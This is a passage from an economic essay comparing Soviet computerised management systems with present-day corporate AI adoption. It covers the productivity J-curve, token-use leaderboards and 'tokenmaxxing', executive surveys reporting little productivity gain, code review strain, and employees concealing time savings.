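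All four explanations have Soviet counterparts, but mismeasurement worked in the opposite direction. American statistics probably understated the gains from computers, whereas the Soviet formulas attributed to computers improvements that had other causes. Redistribution could occur even without a market, because if a printout helped one factory get more steel, another got less. Paying computer staff by the number of subsystems was a clear example of mismanagement. The lag is the most interesting explanation for the Soviet case because it is the only one of the four problems that time alone might fix.

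Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found a precedent in electricity for the delay between adopting computers and becoming more productive. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920. Steam-powered factories ran their machines by belts from long rotating shafts. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors.

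*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains how such a transition can look like failure. A new technology doesn't pay without complementary investment in reorganisation, training and data work. Statistics include the cost of this work but omit most of what it produces.

Suppose 100 workers make 10,000 chairs a year, or 100 each. Their factory buys computers and takes ten workers off production for a year to redesign its ordering and train the others. The other 90 make 9,000 chairs, so measured productivity across all 100 workers falls to 90 chairs each. If the new procedures are worth as much as the 1,000 missing chairs, true productivity hasn't changed. The next year all 100 return to production and make 11,500 chairs. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, from 90 to 115, though the factory is only 15 percent above where it started. A graph of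 measured productivity over this period looks like a J.

Suppose a second factory buys the same computers, gives them to the bookkeepers and changes nothing else. It makes 10,000 chairs every year, so it looks better than the reorganising factory in the first year but never improves. Poor early results are therefore not enough to identify which kind of factory one is looking at. One has to find out whether anybody is doing the work of those ten people.

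Growth in output per hour in American business eventually rose from about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3 percent a year over the following decade, before slowing again. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the initial acceleration to the production and use of information technology.

The evidence for reorganisation comes from studies of individual firms. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms and found that computers' contribution was up to five times greater over five to seven years than over one year. In *Beyond the Productivity Paradox* (1998), they reported that firms combining computers with decentralised work were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how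 they worked could be worse off than if they had done nothing, which resembles the Lithuanian finding.

These are correlations, and well-run firms may be good at both computers and organisation. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) had a better test in *Americans Do IT Better*. They found that British establishments began to get more out of their computers after American multinationals took them over, but similar establishments taken over by other multinationals did not. They linked the difference to the way American firms managed people.

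Two decades of ASUs look more like the second chair factory, since enterprises mostly kept their old procedures, which managers often had no authority to change. Seligman reported that enterprises ordinarily had to follow an internal structure prescribed for their size and industry, so that ministries could supervise them easily. An American factory owner who kept the old shafts could change his mind later, but a Soviet director needed permission and might face a higher target if the change succeeded.

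The Soviet Union did make another kind of large, unmeasured investment, in the labour of designers and programmers, but most of that labour went into fitting computers to those procedures. Some enterprises reorganised the flow of documents, so there was at least some complementary investment.

The pattern of adoption also counts against the view that the gains were simply delayed. American factories adopted electric motors faster as they learned how to use them, whereas Soviet enterprises' adoption of management systems slowed after the early 1970s.

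Still, 20 years is only about half the time electrification took. The CIA's contractor thought the real computerisation of Soviet society was just beginning in the mid-1980s, with microcomputers that bookkeepers and economists could use at their own desks. Mikhail Gorbachev was also giving enterprises somewhat more autonomy, which might have let them reorganise, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, before anyone could see whether they would.

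## Whether the precedent holds for companies adopting AI

Writers who warn about AI have drawn on communist economic history before, but mostly on parts other than the ASUs. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey comes closest in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He follows Friedrich Hayek, who held that the main difficulty of central planning was gathering local knowledge, more than processing data. Officials in Moscow directed all innovation at Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley, while American inventors moved between start-ups that tried many things at once. Frey concludes that central bureaucracies are good at catching up with known technology but bad at inventing new technology. He fears that party control in China and corporate concentration in the United States will hold back AI in the same way.

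This argument is mainly about who develops new technology, and a company that buys AI tools for its accountants isn't trying to develop any. Hayek's point does apply, because the company's head office also doesn't know much of what its staff know. But that is true of every large company, and many of them eventually benefited a lot from computers.

In *The AI Great Leap Forward* (2026), the machine learning blogger Hanchung Lee thinks companies that order everyone to use AI are repeating China's Great Leap Forward. In 1958 Mao ordered villages to make steel, and farmers melted down their cooking pots and reported huge output, but the metal was useless. Officials also inflated their grain harvests. The state requisitioned grain based on those reports, and people starved. At companies today, Lee argues, teams build AI tools that they don't know how to test, each team claims to have saved more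 time than the last, and the board is pleased and invests more.

Lee's essay is partly satire and offers little data. Its analogy also differs from the Soviet case, because Chinese officials overstated their harvests, while Soviet managers usually had reason to understate what their plants could produce. An employee required to use AI might do both, exaggerating how much they use it and hiding how much time it saves.

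The flyingpenguin blog post *Silicon Valley Renamed "Soviet Volley" to Represent AI Token Fraud Economics* likens counts of AI use to the reports that Soviet factories sent to Gosplan. *Automation of production and management in the USSR* (Gribov, 2026) draws parallels between automation at a Soviet oil and gas association and today's digitalisation. Nobody seems to have compared the ASUs themselves with companies' adoption of AI in any detail, so the comparison has to draw directly on the records of each.

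### Counting use instead of results

The two cases are most alike in what organisations chose to count. Soviet computer staff earned bonuses for the number of subsystems they installed. In early 2026 several large American technology companies were ranking employees by how many tokens they used, tokens being the units of text that AI models process and providers bill for. Using more tokens than the work needs in order to score well soon became known as "tokenmaxxing".

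Gergely Orosz spoke to engineers at several of these companies for *The Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about the software industry. At Meta, an employee had built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Together they used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. This would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, though Orosz assumed Meta had a discount and might have paid over $100 million. Engineers said the people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work.

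Salesforce expected its engineers to spend at least $170 a month on two AI coding tools and let them look up one another's spending. Some engineers had the tools build products unrelated to their jobs. Others checked what their colleagues spent and aimed to spend slightly more than the average. A Microsoft engineer admitted asking AI for answers that were ten times faster to find in the company's documentation.

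Amazon employees used the company's AI tool for trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, according to a Financial Times report cited in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them their usage counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching the counts anyway. Ankit Jain, a founder quoted in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026), described engineers splitting work into more turns than it needed. Soviet computer chiefs had split up their accounting systems for much the same reason.

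These accounts come from a few people, and nobody has measured how much of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was wasted. One Meta engineer suspected that heavy use was the real goal because records of it could help train the company's next coding model, in which case the leaderboard rewarded what Meta wanted.

Tracking how much employees use AI can also be sensible for a while. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (2026), Evan Conaway of DORA, a research group that studies software teams, wrote that a leaderboard of AI use might get the roughly 30 percent of developers with little or no trust in AI's output to try it. It could also identify people with good methods to teach. Conaway still thought the drawbacks were larger. Shopify seems to have avoided most of them. It built a leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering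 asked the biggest spenders what they were using the tokens for.

The other companies changed course quickly. Meta's leaderboard was gone a day after the news site The Information published the figures, and Amazon retired its own. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and in June capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*. Microsoft had run its leaderboard since January, but by August one of its executive vice-presidents had told staff in an email quoted by LeadDev that "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for".

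That took about seven months. Soviet authorities were still judging computer centres by their machines' running hours in 1985, 19 years after the large-scale programme began, although specialists complained in print about systems that brought little benefit. The difference was probably that Uber's managers had to pay for the waste with the company's own money and could stop it without asking anyone.

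Companies have continued to measure token use since the leaderboards ended, though. In LeadDev's survey, 58 percent of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57 percent said this was an ineffective measure of its value. Measuring token use does less harm than rewarding it, but the Amazon employees' worries suggest that staff may doubt their employers keep the two separate.

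### Whether the gains are missing

The broadest evidence on results comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms surveyed, 69 percent used AI. But 89 percent of executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent.

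*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reported similar answers from a US Census Bureau survey. About 18 percent of businesses were using AI, and 95.7 percent of answers reported no resulting change in employment. In the Soviet Union, the state guaranteed employment, so an unchanged workforce revealed little about whether a computer was useful. The same result is somewhat more informative in the United States, where firms can dismiss people they no longer need.

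Central bank surveys of executives are in one respect better evidence of small gains than historians have for the ASUs. Soviet enterprises reported large savings to superiors who wanted to hear about them, and the real savings remain unknown. Executives answering these surveys have no obvious reason to understate AI's benefits, though they may have reason to exaggerate them to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity improvements on earnings calls, even though its effects aren't clear in aggregate data.

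The survey could still have missed real gains, because it defined productivity as sales per employee. Suppose AI lets a translation agency translate 25 percent more pages per employee. If its competitors do the same and prices fall by 20 percent, its sales per employee don't change, but customers get more for their money.

National statistics adjust for prices and should catch some of this, but they don't show much effect from AI either. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth had been small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes older than generative AI. In November 2026, Emily Peck of the news site Axios reported in *AI's anti-change agents* that AI's effect still wasn't clearly visible in the overall productivity numbers.

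One would expect gains first in programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who had not, a kind of comparison the Soviet savings formulas lacked. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. The cumulative effect was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

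But these developers started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not. Some of the new apps may just have taken users from old ones, as Brynjolfsson suggested that firms with computers had taken customers from one another.

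Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose coding and the remaining human work count equally in the standard formula for combining them:

output = (½ × coding<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human work<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

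The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Coding and human work both start at 1, so output does too. If coding rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

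The stable share of reversals is encouraging but weak evidence of quality, because a reversal happens only if somebody notices a problem, and reviewers' approvals without comment roughly doubled. By the study's own account, its measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Pull requests also measure activity, so doubling their number does not necessarily double what customers receive.

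Even so, this looks better than most of the ASU record. A 30 percent rise in releases is much larger than the few percent that the best Soviet optimisation projects reported, although releases and factory output are different measures. AI tools also improve far faster than Soviet mainframes did. After two decades of ASUs, Soviet users were still short of terminals and large disks. Within a few years, programmers went from tools that complete a line to agents that work on their own, and the price of tokens has fallen by 90 percent since 2023. Answers about the three years before January 2026 therefore mostly describe weaker tools than companies have now.

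### Reorganisation and what employees conceal

Better tools may not be enough if companies keep working as before. The J-curve explanation of delayed gains holds only if companies are reorganising their work, and there is little sign of this outside software. Peck described a dinner at which personnel executives discussed why individual gains weren't becoming company gains. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Others thought they might need to redesign entire workflows. Some companies were putting off large changes for fear of security breaches and legal liability.

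In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, reported by Rogelberg, 42 percent said regular AI use saved them about eight hours a week, but 66 percent had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time. Consultants earn money by reorganising companies, so their view that companies need it deserves some caution. The employees may also have overestimated the time they saved. But if the saved hours go unused, that would explain how people can save time without their employer producing more.

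Software companies have changed more. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up with the extra code by replacing some human review with automated review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a firm, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. In the same study's survey, developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. Removing a check is also an easy way to reorganise, and the problems it causes may take years to appear.

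Still, AI might take over the work surrounding its calculations, which no Soviet computer could have done. If it doubled the amount of review and planning people could do, output in the formula above would more than double, whereas faster coding alone added about a quarter. A company might then gain a great deal without the long redesign that electric motors required, because the tools had become good enough to do the remaining steps.

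It is less certain whether employees will help with this. If five people each save eight hours of a 40-hour week, together they save the equivalent of one full-time job. If they report it, their manager may give them a quarter more work or dismiss one of them. This is close to planning from the achieved level, and the safe response is to keep quiet, as Soviet directors did.

Some employees reportedly conceal what they know. Lee describes companies asking employees to write down their expertise as instructions for AI agents. Some employees allegedly leave out the rare cases that the instructions must cover to work in practice, or make the instructions depend on documents that only they maintain. Conaway had heard of developers who kept their best AI methods from colleagues to outrank them. Neither indicates how common this is.

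Mark Ma, who studies technology in business, offers broader but indirect evidence in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Ma and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews, along with companies' financial results and announcements about AI and layoffs. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and firms whose employees were more negative about AI were less productive. Ma thinks fear of layoffs is destroying AI's productivity gains. The link may instead arise because struggling firms cut jobs, which makes their employees unhappier.

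The fear may not be widespread, either. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, while executives expected AI to reduce it. Employees who don't expect to lose their jobs have less reason to hide anything, though that could change if they learned what executives expect.

Hiding efficiency gains is also harder and less necessary than it was in a Soviet factory. At Meta, for example, engineers could read the prompts their colleagues had given to AI. An employee who finds a better way of working can ask for a raise or take the skill to another employer, whereas a Soviet director who revealed spare capacity only got a higher target.

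### Competition, prices and the freedom to stop

Companies adopting AI can correct mistakes in ways that Soviet enterprises mostly could not, such as by cancelling a subscription or switching supplier. If they waste enough money, their profits fall and competitors may take their customers. Peck reported that companies outside the technology sector were already pulling back. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat among the large American companies in the S&P 500 index other than the seven biggest technology firms.

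The contrast with the Soviet Union is partial. After the mid-1970s, ministries shifted from enterprise systems, which had the poorer reputation, towards process control. But the shift took most of a decade, and total appropriations for ASUs kept rising.

Competition corrects waste only when the waste puts a company behind its rivals. If every insurer wastes 1 percent of its revenue on tokens, none loses ground. Competition can even encourage waste. One recruiter told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30 percent of their senior executives because they couldn't "make the jump into AI". An executive at such a company might well keep an expensive tool that does nothing, much as a Soviet ministry could report an installed system whether or not anyone benefited from it.

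Mistakes can also take a long time to correct. MIT researchers writing in Fortune (2025) cited General Motors as a warning for companies adopting AI. GM spent heavily on robots in the 1980s but failed to catch up with Toyota, which gained more from how it organised people. Although GM had strong competitors and was free to change its methods, it kept losing ground for decades and filed for bankruptcy only in 2009.

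Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the companies that pushed token use hardest, had all invested heavily in AI. Roytburg noted that the rising value of Anthropic had supplied nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. These companies therefore had reasons to encourage AI use even where it did little for their own productivity. An ordinary manufacturer or insurer has no such stake, so it has more reason to stop paying for tools that don't help.
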